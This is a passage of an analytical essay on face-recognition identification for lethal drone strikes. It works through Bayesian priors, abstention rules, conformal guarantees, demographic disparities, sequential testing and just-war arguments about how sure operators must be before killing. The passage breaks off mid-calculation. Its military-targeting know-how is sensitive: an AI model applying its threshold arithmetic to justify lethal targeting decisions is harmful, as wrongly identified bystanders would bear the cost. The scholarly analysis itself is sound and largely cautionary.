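The prior comes from intelligence gathered before the drone arrives. The table shows how the same alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 68, changes different priors.

| Probability before the alarm | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.68% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 99.0% |

With this system, the operators would have to be about 59% sure that the man was X before the alarm could make them 99% sure.

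Suppose an informant who is right 90% of the time reports that X is one of five men in a yard. If nothing else distinguishes them, each man has an 18% prior probability of being X, and an alarm on one of them raises his to 94%. Most of the improvement over 0.68% comes from the informant.

Now suppose one of the five is X's brother, who sets off the alarm half the time. Before the alarm, the man on the screen has an 18% chance of being X, a 20% chance of being the brother and a 62% chance of being someone else. The probability that he is X after the alarm is

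(0.18 × 0.68) / (0.18 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.01) = 54%.

Intelligence that leads a drone to a wanted man's home raises the prior probability that a person seen there is him, but it may also bring the drone to the people most likely to be mistaken for him.

Any error in the prior odds carries over in full to the posterior odds. If the informant is really right only 30% of the time, the prior for each man is 6%, and the alarm raises it to only 81% even without the brother. Operators who believed the figure was 94% would be wrong three times as often as they expected, and better calibration of the face scores would not reveal the mistake.

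The prior can also contain the same evidence as the match. Suppose one of the 100 false alarms leads an analyst to record that X was seen in the area. A second team reads the report, puts the probability that the man seen was X at 60%, and films him again. The system raises another alarm, and the team raises its estimate to 99%. But both alarms come from the same resemblance, so the man is still a bystander more than 99 times in 100.

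## When the system should decline to name anyone

A system that always returns its closest match will assign a name to every stranger. Abstention means giving no name because the evidence is too weak. Three situations call for abstention, and each needs its own check.

| Situation | What the system checks | What could help next |
|---|---|---|
| The image is too poor | Image quality, before the search | A better image |
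| The person is probably not on the watchlist | Whether the best match is strong enough | Usually nothing: he is a stranger |
| Two listed people fit about equally well | The gap between the two best candidates | Evidence that tells those two apart |

### Rejecting poor images

A quality gate rejects a poor image before the software searches with it. *FaceOracle* (2025) explains that the international standard for face image quality allows both a unified score, which rates the whole image, and component measures, which each rate one aspect of it, such as pose, exposure or whether the face is covered. A drone's operators can respond to a poor pose value by waiting for the person to turn their head, but a low unified score wouldn't show them what was wrong with the image.

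To test whether a quality score is useful, testers discard the worst-rated images step by step and recalculate the error rate on the rest. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (2025) calls the resulting error-versus-discard curve the standard tool. The curve usually plots the false non-match rate (FNMR) against the share of images discarded. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) notes that a flat curve means the score has no influence on errors.

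*AFID* (2026) gives an example with fingerprints instead of faces. Discarding the worst-rated 20% of prints lowered the share of searches that ranked the wrong person first from 32.4% to 22.0%. A perfect quality score would have lowered it to 15.5%. Out of every 100 prints, the 20 discarded included about 15 that would have given a wrong answer and 5 that would have given the right one.

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* reports that NIST studies image quality by degrading a fixed set of photographs by known amounts, for example with several strengths of blur. Because the people and the gallery stay the same, any change in the error rate comes from the degradation. Real footage combines blur, shadow and awkward angles, so a quality check tuned on single defects may accept images with a bad combination of them.

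Quality gates do little to stop a system from accepting strangers as listed people, because a sharp picture of a stranger who looks like a listed person passes the gate. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, measured how well an image-quality score picks out wrong decisions on IJB-C, a public face benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results were 0.91 for listed people given the wrong name, 0.77 for listed people wrongly rejected, and only 0.61 for strangers wrongly accepted.

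### Rejecting people who are not on the list

Systems usually decline to name anyone when the best match score falls below a threshold, but the right threshold shifts with image quality. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* tests an alternative that needs no threshold. Ten networks search the same gallery, and the system gives a name only if all ten rank the same person first. If the person is in the gallery, every network should rank their photograph first, whereas a stranger's closest lookalike should vary between networks.

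The experiment used police photographs of Black men and searched for 2,123 people in galleries of 2,500 to about 12,900. The comparison method was a score threshold that the researchers reset for every gallery and image quality, using knowledge no operator would have. They set it so that the rate of naming strangers equaled the rate of missing listed people. A stricter threshold would have named fewer strangers but missed more listed people.

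| Share given a name | Clear photographs | Photographs reduced to 14 × 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people, ten networks | about 100% | 28–46% |
| Strangers, ten networks | 6–8% | 2–3% |
| Listed people, ideal threshold | nearly 100% | 63–72% |
| Strangers, ideal threshold | 0.1–0.5% | 28–38% |

On the worst images, when the ten networks agreed on a person, they were right 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the threshold. The 97% to 99% figure covers only people who were in the gallery and excludes strangers, for whom any name is wrong.

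On clear photographs, requiring all the networks to agree was much worse than using a threshold at rejecting strangers. In a crowd of 10,000 with one listed man, a 5.7% false positive rate (the figure for the largest gallery with one image per person) would produce about 570 wrong names and one right one. The networks shared a design and training data and differed only in their starting weights, so they could easily pick the same lookalike. More varied networks might do better, but the researchers did not test any.

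A single threshold also treats every listed person the same, although strangers get high scores against some faces. In *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) adjust for this. For each listed person, they measure how well face, gait and body-shape software separates that person's images from everyone else's, and give more weight to whatever works best. They then compare each new score with the highest scores that other listed people get against that person.

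The table gives the miss rate at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, with the standard deviation over ten trials. QME is a competing method that learns to combine the scores according to image quality.

| Test set | People | Identity-conditioned fusion | QME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCVID (video) | 151 | 9.2% ± 1.4 | 11.2% ± 1.2 |
| MEVID (video) | 54 | 49.0% ± 18.5 | 51.2% ± 6.1 |
| LTCC (images) | 75 | 31.1% ± 19.0 | 60.7% ± 8.5 |

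Taking the highest of the separate scores already gave 32.6% on LTCC, so the gain there is less dramatic than it looks. The tests are also very small. Each trial treated a fifth of the people as strangers, which on MEVID means about 11 people and roughly 60 searches, so an FPIR of 1% amounts to less than one false positive. The method also needs several images of each listed person, and many watchlists hold only one per person.

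### When two listed people fit equally well

Suppose X and his brother are both on the watchlist, and the system gives a probability of 48% to X, 47% to his brother and 5% to nobody on the list. X's match score is high enough to pass any reasonable threshold, but naming him would be wrong more often than right. The system can detect this by checking either the gap between the top two candidates or the probability of the top one.

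Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, reflects how widely the probability is spread and can be lower when the risk of error is higher. A 50–50 split between two brothers has an entropy of 0.69. If one man has 80% and the other 499 names share the remaining 20% equally, the entropy is 1.74. A system with an abstention threshold between these values would answer in the first case, with a 50% risk of error, and abstain in the second, where the risk is only 20%. Erlygin and colleagues identify this mismatch and argue for using the risk of the decision itself.

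### Chow's rule

Each of the three situations should lower the probability of the best name, so one rule can cover them all if the probabilities are right. It is known as Chow's rule and dates from 1970. Let a wrong name cost *E*, an abstention cost *A* and a correct name cost nothing. If the best name has a posterior probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, while abstaining costs *A*. Naming is cheaper only if

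(1 − p)E < A, which means p > 1 − A/E.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention that is 0.2 times as bad as an error. The system should then name someone only if the probability that the name is correct is above 80%, so it would give a name at either 88% or 96%. If a wrong name is 1,000 times as bad as an abstention, the probability must be above 99.9%. This calculation does not determine how large the ratio should be when the action is a killing.

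*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining can vary from case to case. A drone that can circle for another hour loses little by waiting, while one that is low on fuel may lose the target. Letting the penalty vary is dangerous when people set it under pressure. If the operators decide that losing X would be a tenth as bad as killing the wrong man, instead of a thousandth, the required probability falls from 99.9% to 90%, even though the evidence is the same.

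*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact posterior probabilities, which nobody has in practice. With even prior odds, the fitted curve from the earlier calibration example would give 99.91% for a score of 4.5 when the true probability was 99.75%, so a system with a 99.9% threshold would name someone when it should abstain.

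### Error against coverage

Raising the required probability lowers the error rate, but the system answers less often. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines coverage as the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, which here is the error rate. To plot selective risk against coverage, a tester sorts the identity claims by probability and removes the least certain ones first. The following example with 1,000 claims is invented.

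| Coverage | Names given | Wrong names | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 20% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

If the ranking were perfect, the error rate would reach zero at 90% coverage, because the system would withhold exactly the 100 wrong names. If the ranking were useless, the error rate would stay at about 10% at every coverage level. The bottom row matters most for a lethal decision, but its error rate is based on a single error.

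Erlygin and colleagues propose MPRisk to improve the ranking. It calculates a probability for every person on the list and one for "not on the list". When the system has given a name, the risk is the probability that the person being identified is unlisted plus the probability that they are somebody else on the list. When the system has rejected them, the risk is the probability that they are listed. If all errors are weighted equally, this is Chow's rule applied to watchlists.

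MPRisk also adds a penalty that flags rejections where the embedding itself is very uncertain. A badly damaged picture of a listed man can produce an embedding far from every gallery entry, so the model wrongly assigns a probability close to 1 that he is a stranger.

Erlygin and colleagues score each method from 0, for removing cases at random, to 1, for removing all the errors first. The scores on IJB-C were:

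| Method | FPIR 5% | FPIR 10% | FPIR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRisk, tuned | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| HolUE, an earlier method | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| MPRisk with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

On IJB-B, a related face benchmark, MPRisk scored 0.67 and HolUE 0.54 at an FPIR of 5%. Most of MPRisk's advantage comes from tuning the weights on labelled data that match the test, and the researchers did not check what happens when the gallery changes. The lowest FPIR in the table is 5%, five times the rate that produced about 100 false alarms in the crowd of 10,000.

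The probabilities would also need correcting before anyone used them for the drone. The model calculates them as if half the people it scans were on the list. If it gives 99% for "listed" in a crowd with one listed man in 10,000, the true figure is about 1%.

### Returning a set of names

Conformal prediction returns a set of names instead of one. The tester takes *n* images of known people and scores how badly the correct name fitted each, for example as 1 minus the probability the system gave it. The tester then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a 99% target, the cut-off is the score in position 0.99 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. For a new image, the system keeps every name whose score is no larger than the cut-off. A set with several names, or none, is a reason to abstain.

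The set will contain the correct name at least 99% of the time if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that they could all have come from one shuffled pile. This holds however poor the network is, but a worse network returns larger sets.

The guarantee allows errors in 1% of all searches, but the error rate can be higher among searches that return exactly one name. If only 5% of searches return one name and all the permitted errors fall among them, a fifth of those names would be wrong.

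The standard method also assumes that the right answer is always among the known names. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee fails when new people are common enough. In the crowd of 10,000, sets made up only of watchlist names could contain the right answer for at most one person.

One remedy is to add a symbol, a "joker", that stands for everyone not seen before. The method includes the joker unless there is enough evidence that the person is already known. It estimates how common new people are partly from the number of people who appear exactly once in the data, since many one-time appearances suggest more new people will follow. In tests on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the method met its 80% target with every amount of data tried, while the standard method fell short when data were scarce.

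The joker works only if the people in the reference data and the people filmed come from the same source, and a watchlist is not a sample of passers-by. Even with a proper sample, if X is one person in 10,000, a system that always answered "not on the list" would be right for the other 9,999. It would satisfy a 99.9% guarantee without ever recognising X.

### Risk control in facial retrieval

Risk control extends the idea from sets that miss the right answer to other kinds of error. Siddiqui and Rafi (2026), in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, use it to decide how many images a search should return. The software estimates the uncertainty of each probe and returns more images when the uncertainty is high. A calibration step finds the smallest multiplier that keeps the chance of missing the true match below a chosen limit, with a safety margin of

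√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where *n* is the number of calibration searches and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration itself was unlucky. With δ at 5% and a risk limit of 5%, the tester needs about 600 searches even if none of them misses. A limit of 1% takes about 15,000 and a limit of 0.1% about 1.5 million. Sharper formulas need fewer when errors are rare.

On IMFDB, a set of 34,512 images of 100 Indian film actors, the system met a 5% limit with an average of about 10 images per search. Siddiqui and Rafi then applied models trained on those images to SCFace, which contains surveillance pictures of 130 people taken from up to 4.2 metres away. At the same 5% limit, the average rose to 227 images, or about 226 when the pictures were restored first.

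Siddiqui and Rafi report that the system also kept to its risk limits on SCFace, but no theorem guarantees this when the images differ from the calibration data. SCFace has 32 images per person, so a list of 226 images must show at least eight people. An investigator could work through such a list, but for the drone's operators it amounts to an abstention. The risk limit also controls how often the search misses a listed person, whereas the operators need a limit on how often it returns names for a stranger.

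### How a 1% guarantee can hide deadly smoke

Suppose that 95% of the drone's images are clear, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 5% are smoky, with an error rate of 16%. The average is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16% = 0.99%.

The system meets its guarantee that, on average, at most 1% of the names it gives are wrong, but a man filmed through smoke is 80 times as likely to get a wrong name as a man filmed clearly. Of 10,000 names, 9,500 come from clear images and 19 of those are wrong (0.2%), while 500 come from smoky images and 80 of those are wrong (16%). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns in general terms that a guarantee on average does not rule out such differences between groups.

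The average error rate holds only while the mix of images stays the same. In a battle where half the images are smoky, the error rate is 8.1%. If the software can recognise smoke, abstaining on every smoky image lowers the error rate to 0.2% and, in the original mix, reduces coverage by only 5%.

### Guarantees for each condition and group

Testers can also calibrate each condition separately. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) tested this on synthetic faces, using software that checks passport photographs for 14 kinds of defect. When good and defective photographs were calibrated together, the sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended, but only 37% of the time for photographs with one particular defect, too few shades of colour. Calibrating the two classes separately raised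 that 37% to an average of 89% over ten splits of the data, with single splits ranging from 77% to 98%.

Separate calibration did not make the decisions more accurate than ordinary abstention. A version of Chow's rule sent 9.6% of decisions back for a new photograph and wrongly flagged 2.7% of acceptable cases, compared with 10.4% and 3.9% for the conformal method. Both let through 3.9% of the real defects. The conformal method does add a guarantee for each class.

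The guarantee requires calibration data for every class. To allow an error rate of α, the tester needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite and the set contains every answer. Four image conditions and five population groups make 20 combinations, so a 0.1% guarantee for each needs about 20,000 cases, preferably of different people. With this minimum number of cases, the cut-off for each combination depends on its single worst case.

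For the drone, the most useful class to calibrate on is people who are not on the list, because calibrating on them directly limits how many strangers the system names. In the crowd of 10,000, a 99% posterior required an FPIR of about one in 1.5 million. A conformal guarantee at that level would require calibration data from at least 1.5 million strangers, filmed under the same conditions.

When groups do not overlap, testers can calibrate each one separately, as *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) describes. But a man can belong to several groups at once, such as "young" and "filmed at dusk". *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides a method that covers any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones, if the list is written in advance. A group left off the list, such as "bearded men seen through dust", has no guarantee of its own.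 *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that no useful method can cover every sizeable subgroup without further assumptions.

### Unequal abstention

Abstention can lower the average error rate while raising it for one group. Suppose that 90% of names go to group A, with 4% of them wrong, and 10% go to group B, with 10% wrong. The average error rate is 4.6%. If the system then withholds the less certain half of the names in each group, the error rate might fall to 1% for A but rise to 12% for B, for an average of 2.1%. This can happen when strangers in group B get falsely high scores, because the system then keeps the wrong names and withholds right ones.

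*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, and calls this failure insidious because the average still looks good. It found that abstention can still work well when a model is equally accurate for all groups before it abstains. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that abstention based on confidence falls unevenly on small subgroups. It also cites work showing that a system that must decide every case cannot meet some standards of fairness, so requiring an answer every time would not solve the problem.

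Quality gates can introduce a demographic gap of their own. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that the standard measures exposure on facial skin, so skin tone can affect the result, and proposes measuring the white of the eye instead. That could work at a passport office, but probably not on a distant face whose eyes are four pixels apart. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) checked every measure in the standard for differences by age, gender and skin tone, and found that particular algorithms need correcting.

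Frequent abstention protects a group's bystanders if nothing happens to people the system declines to name, but it burdens them if soldiers stop or detain those people. Testers therefore need to report both coverage and error rate for each group.

### What should happen after an abstention

Chow's rule sets the penalty for abstaining equal to the harm of doing nothing, so the reasoning fails if the operators fire anyway. In the table of 1,000 claims, a system that answers half the time has an error rate of 1% on the names it gives, but 95 of the 500 names it withholds (19%) are wrong. The 1% error rate does not apply to the claims an operator acts on when he overrides the abstentions.

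When the system abstains, the default should be to take no action against the person. The screen should not show the withheld name as a "best guess", and nobody should be able to lower the threshold during the operation. Commanders should not count abstentions as failures, because that would push operators to override them and developers to make them rarer. None of the four recognition methods from 2026 comes with a test of how operators respond when the system gives no name.

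Taking another picture after an abstention is reasonable, and Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova's system requests one when a passport photograph is doubtful. But a drone that keeps filming a stranger until the system names him has not really abstained. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing a false name, 50 attempts would produce at least one 39% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because false matches tend to recur on the same people, but still above 1%. The operators should fix the number of attempts beforehand and treat them all as one decision, counting the abstentions as evidence too.

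## How sure one must be before an act that cannot be undone

Once the system gives a name and a probability, the operators have to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. That depends on how bad it would be to kill the wrong person compared with letting the intended target go.

Let *p* be the probability that the man in the yard is X and that the law allows an attack on X. Killing the right man brings a gain *B*, killing the wrong man brings a loss *L*, and holding fire brings neither. Firing then has an expected value of

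pB − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if

p > L / (L + B).

Chow's rule applies similar reasoning to giving a name. The table shows the result for three values of *L*. Its last column shows how sure the operators would already have to be for an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 68, as in the crowd of 10,000, to bring them to the required level.

| Loss from a wrong killing | Probability required | Share of wrong killings at that level | Probability needed before the alarm |
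|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10B | 0.909 | 1 in 11 | 13% |
| L = 100B | 0.990 | 1 in 101 | 60% |
| L = 1,000B | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 | 94% |

The last column applies only if nobody doubts X's status. In the earlier example, doubt about status left a combined probability of about 89%, so *p* would be too low for any row.

Criminal courts face a similar trade-off. *Punishment and Moral Risk* (2018) suggests that proof beyond a reasonable doubt may mean 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, because people would rather fail to punish the guilty than punish the innocent. In the formula, those percentages correspond to a loss of 9, 19 or 99 times the gain.

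The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on how much a decision-maker values a life. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for an ordinary commercial profit. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody is inside, she values that person's life at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If she thinks the chance is 1%, the limit is 100 times the profit. An operator who would fire when 95% sure treats a bystander's death as at most 19 times as bad as losing X.

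### What another look is worth

The formula compares firing now with never firing, but the operators can often wait and look again. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for building projects that would destroy a landscape. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed the idea of quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

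Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain cost and benefit with its average and build if the net benefit is positive. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a risk-neutral planner, because the averages leave out the chance to learn something that would change the decision. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concludes that investors should therefore commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

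Suppose the operators are 95% sure and *L* = 10*B*. Firing now is worth

0.95B − 0.05 × 10B = 0.45B.

This is above zero, so under the basic formula firing is better than holding fire. Suppose a second look would settle who the man is. If he is X, they fire and gain *B*, and if he is not, they hold fire and lose nothing. With no risk of losing him, waiting is worth 0.95*B*, more than twice as much as firing immediately. If there is a chance *q* that he gets away first, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 0.95*B*, which is still better than firing immediately unless *q* exceeds about 53%.

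In general, firing now is better only if *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L* / *pB*.

| Probability | Loss from a wrong killing | Value of firing now | Fire now only if the chance of losing him exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10B | 0.45B | 53% |
| 0.99 | 10B | 0.89B | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100B | −0.01B | never |
| 0.999 | 100B | 0.90B | 10% |

Few looks settle the question. Suppose an independent source correctly identifies X 90% of the time and mistakes other men for him 5% of the time. In the table's first case, waiting for that source is worth 0.83*B*, and the break-even chance of losing the man falls from 53%, the figure for a look that settles the question, to 46%. Another frame from the same camera adds almost nothing. With the earlier figures for a second alarm, 95% for X and 90% for a stranger, waiting is worth 0.4525*B*, compared with 0.45*B* for acting at once. A 0.6% chance of losing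 the man would cancel that gain.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the developer built anything. When building is itself the way to learn, the case for delay is weaker. That exception hardly applies to the drone, because even if a strike reveals who the man was, it is too late to help him. The forest analogy fails in another way, because X may kill someone while the operators wait, whereas a forest does no harm while the planners study it.

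### Wald's test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The operators first choose α, the chance they will accept of taking a stranger for X, and β, the chance they will accept of dismissing X as a stranger. These set two limits on the likelihood ratio, which are approximately

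upper limit = (1 − β) / α and lower limit = β / (1 − α).

After each look, they multiply the running likelihood ratio by the ratio for the new result. They accept that the man is X if the product is at or above the upper limit, rule him out if it is at or below the lower limit, and otherwise look again. With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, the limits are 950 and about 0.05. The independent source described above has a likelihood ratio of 18 for a "yes" and about 0.105 for a "no".

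| Results so far | Running likelihood ratio | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 324 | Look again |
| Yes, yes, yes | 5,832 | Accept that he is X |
| Yes, no | 1.9 | Look again |
| No | 0.105 | Look again |
| No, no | 0.011 | Dismiss him |

Wald's test counts every non-match, whereas filming a stranger until the system happens to match him ignores them. A stranger has at most about a 0.1% chance of ever reaching the upper limit, however many looks the operators take. If the looks are independent and equally informative, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average.

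The limits apply to the likelihood ratio, so the operators must still include the prior. If they start from the informant's 18%, they need a ratio of about 4,600 to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, which takes three "yes" results. If they start from a prior of 1 in 10,000, they need a ratio of nearly ten million, which takes six "yes" results in a row.

The guarantee also fails if errors are correlated across looks, as they are across frames of the same face. If the second and third "yes" each have a ratio of only 1.06, the running ratio is about 20 instead of 5,832, and the operators should keep looking.

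Wald's test does not include the risk that the man leaves. When that risk is included, the probability at which the operators should fire falls as their time runs out, because another look becomes less valuable. That probability never falls below *L*/(*L* + *B*), because below that level holding fire is better than shooting, even when there is no time for another look.

### Whether there is a minimum whatever the stakes

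If *L* and *B* count only lives, the formula can permit killing a man who is probably innocent. Suppose that killing X would certainly save 20 people and a wrong strike would kill one. The required probability is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the operators could fire at someone who was 95% likely to be a bystander.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects the "Balancing Approach", on which the certainty a soldier needs depends on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. He argues that it would often allow soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians. As a fixed minimum, he holds that a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone he believes to be a civilian, or anyone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required varies with the consequences of error, and it must reflect the moral difference between killing a person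 and failing to save one. For the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque requires "conclusive reason" to believe that the person is a combatant, except in rare cases.

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, reformulates the minimum as a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. She replaces Haque's reasonable belief with a standard of evidence because relying on what soldiers believe raises conceptual and practical problems. She also argues that once the evidence has passed the minimum, giving extra weight to the difference between killing and letting die counts the same consideration twice. Even if it does not, she thinks the difference deserves little weight when combatants owe special duties to one another.

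The double-counting objection is not decisive, because a rule could include both a minimum and extra weight on killing without counting the same concern twice. The minimum can stop soldiers from trading one person against many, while the extra weight reflects how grave it is to kill an innocent person. A requirement of just over 50% would also allow nearly one wrong killing for every right one, which is hard to defend when the man is doing nothing threatening and the operators could look again.

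### How much checking the stakes require

Someone with a duty to be sure usually also has a duty to check. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, compares Jack and Jill, who both want to know whether a house is empty, Jack because he is counting the town's residents and Jill because she has to demolish it. Jack may only need to knock and shout, but Jill ought to search every room, perhaps twice. If Jill only knocks and shouts, she may be justified in believing the house is empty, but Guerrero suggests we could call her belief "unactionable" for a demolition.

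A face match may likewise be good enough for asking a man his name but not for killing him. Guerrero's argument also applies to the people who supply and approve the system. If nobody has tested its probabilities on footage like the drone's, the operators' sincere 99% confidence doesn't excuse the people who should have run the test.

The principle in Guerrero's title does not give a threshold for mistaken identity. It applies to people who don't know whether a living thing, such as a pig, has significant moral status, except those who believe they have a compelling moral reason to kill. The man in the yard certainly has moral status, and the doubt is about who he is.

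Haque adds that soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they cannot or will not take it. This duty should be comparatively easy to meet with a drone, because flying lower for a better picture endangers no crew, although the operators may alert X or lose the aircraft.

### Weighing harms without a fixed threshold

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, finds insurmountable problems in applying a standard like proof beyond a reasonable doubt to killing, and prefers to build moral duties into decision theory. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar explains that a decision-maker could multiply the strength of each moral reason by the probability that it applies, but give the duty not to harm people more weight than the duty to help them. In the drone example, that extra weight makes *L* larger.

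One of Lazar's arguments against special thresholds concerns a firefighter who may ignore any possibility below 1%. The firefighter could divide "the weather turns bad" into many exact combinations of wind and temperature, each below 1%, and ignore them all. An operator could likewise ignore a 5% chance that a man is a bystander by dividing it among ten neighbours he might be, at 0.5% each. This is a good objection to ignoring small probabilities, but it is weaker against a threshold on the single question of whether the man is a lawful target, because the total chance that he is a bystander is still 5%.

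*Risky Killing* adds that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the killer thought the victim was to be innocent. Lazar argues that taking the greater risk shows more disrespect for the victim and makes his safety depend more on luck. As an illustration, he gives such a killing a cost of 50 if the killer was certain that the victim was liable to be killed, rising to 100 if the killer was certain that he was innocent.

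With a gain of 5, this raises the required probability only from 90.9% to 91.6%. The change is small because anyone near the threshold already thinks the man is probably liable. The argument matters more for reckless killings, where the chance of innocence is large.

### Statistics about a group

Suppose 100 men live in a compound. Ninety-nine are fighters, one is a cook, and nobody can tell which man is the cook. Any man who steps outside is 99% likely to be a fighter. Many people would still object to shooting him, because nothing about him in particular suggests that he is a fighter. Legal philosophers debate similar cases about whether a court may hold someone liable on statistics alone. Guerrero notes that hearsay may justify a belief without being a proper basis for punishing someone.

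A face match is evidence about the man himself because it would usually be absent if he were not X, whereas the figure of 99 in 100 would be the same if he were the cook. One could reply that all evidence is statistical, since even a good eyewitness is right only some of the time, but this difference would remain. The objection therefore applies mainly to the prior, for example when operators reach a high probability because most men in a district belong to an armed group. It also applies to the match when the alternative is X's brother, who might also trigger one.

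A high posterior should not be enough if it comes mostly from such group statistics. The operators would also need evidence that would probably have looked different if this man were not X.

If each of 100 strikes has an independent 99% chance of hitting the right man, the chance that at least one kills the wrong man is 63%. A rule that allows each strike at 99% might therefore seem to forbid a campaign of 100. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individuals, not groups, so what matters is the probability for each person.

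That may be the right account of what the operators owe each man. But whoever sets the threshold can foresee about one wrong killing for every 100 strikes, and is responsible for choosing a policy with that result. Lazar observes that a series of choices can look acceptable one at a time but unacceptable as a whole, and says moral philosophy still needs a theory of how to choose over time.

### When the man they let go kills someone

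Holding fire can also do irreversible harm, though the arguments for caution can obscure this. If the man really is X and goes on to bomb a market, the people he kills are innocent too. Someone who requires 99.9% certainty accepts those deaths in exchange for fewer wrong strikes. On this view, starting the table with *L* = 10*B* assumed the conclusion, because *B* can be larger than *L* when an attack threatens many people.

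The table below accounts for the gain in expected lives saved and varies the weight given to a wrong killing relative to a death that the operators fail to prevent.

| Expected lives saved by killing X | Wrong killing counts the same | Counts 10 times as much | Counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 33% | 83% |

Giving extra weight to killing raises the required probability in every row, but does not keep that probability high when the strike would save 20 people. Only a fixed minimum, such as Haque's or Ferzan's, would rule out the lowest figures.

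Critics of the low figures have a better reply, which is that the gain should include only deaths that nothing but this strike would prevent. If there is a 10% chance that X will mount an attack that kills four people, and guards would stop half of such attacks, killing him saves 0.2 lives on average, so the first row applies. If the operators can find him again tomorrow, the gain from firing today is even smaller.

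The estimate of the threat is also uncertain, and it may come from the same intelligence as the identification. Suppose an analyst expects a strike to save ten lives when it would save only one. If a wrong killing counts ten times as much as a life saved, that mistake alone lowers the required probability of a correct identification from 91% to 50%. A strike on the wrong man also leaves X alive and may warn him.

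One of Lazar's examples suggests a limit on how far Ferzan's point about duties between comrades might increase the gain when X threatens fellow soldiers. Lazar thinks a parent may save their own child from a runaway trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another, but may not divert the trolley into two strangers to save the child. A special bond can justify choosing whom to rescue without justifying killing. The example sets two deaths against one, though, so it does not settle what soldiers may do when the numbers are equal.

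The argument from missed attackers is most convincing when a threat is immediate. In another of Lazar's cases, Allie hears that a sniper is firing into a crowd from her building. Through a telescope she sees a man apparently aiming a rifle, and people are dying while she hesitates. She is 99% sure he is the sniper when she kills him, but he was holding a camera with a long lens. Her decision not to wait is easy to understand, but Lazar holds that she still violated the man's right to life.

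Face recognition is of little use when someone is shooting into a crowd, because he is a threat whoever he is. Operators need to identify a man mainly when his actions don't show that he is dangerous. In those cases, the harm he might do is usually later and less certain, and operators more often have time to look again. The argument for lowering the required probability can therefore hold for an attack in progress, but it is much weaker for a man crossing a yard.

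### When the probability itself is uncertain

A stated probability of 99.9% assumes that the calibration is right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it has failed, perhaps because the footage differs from the test images, and that the true figure would then be 80%. The operators' overall probability is

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 98.9%,

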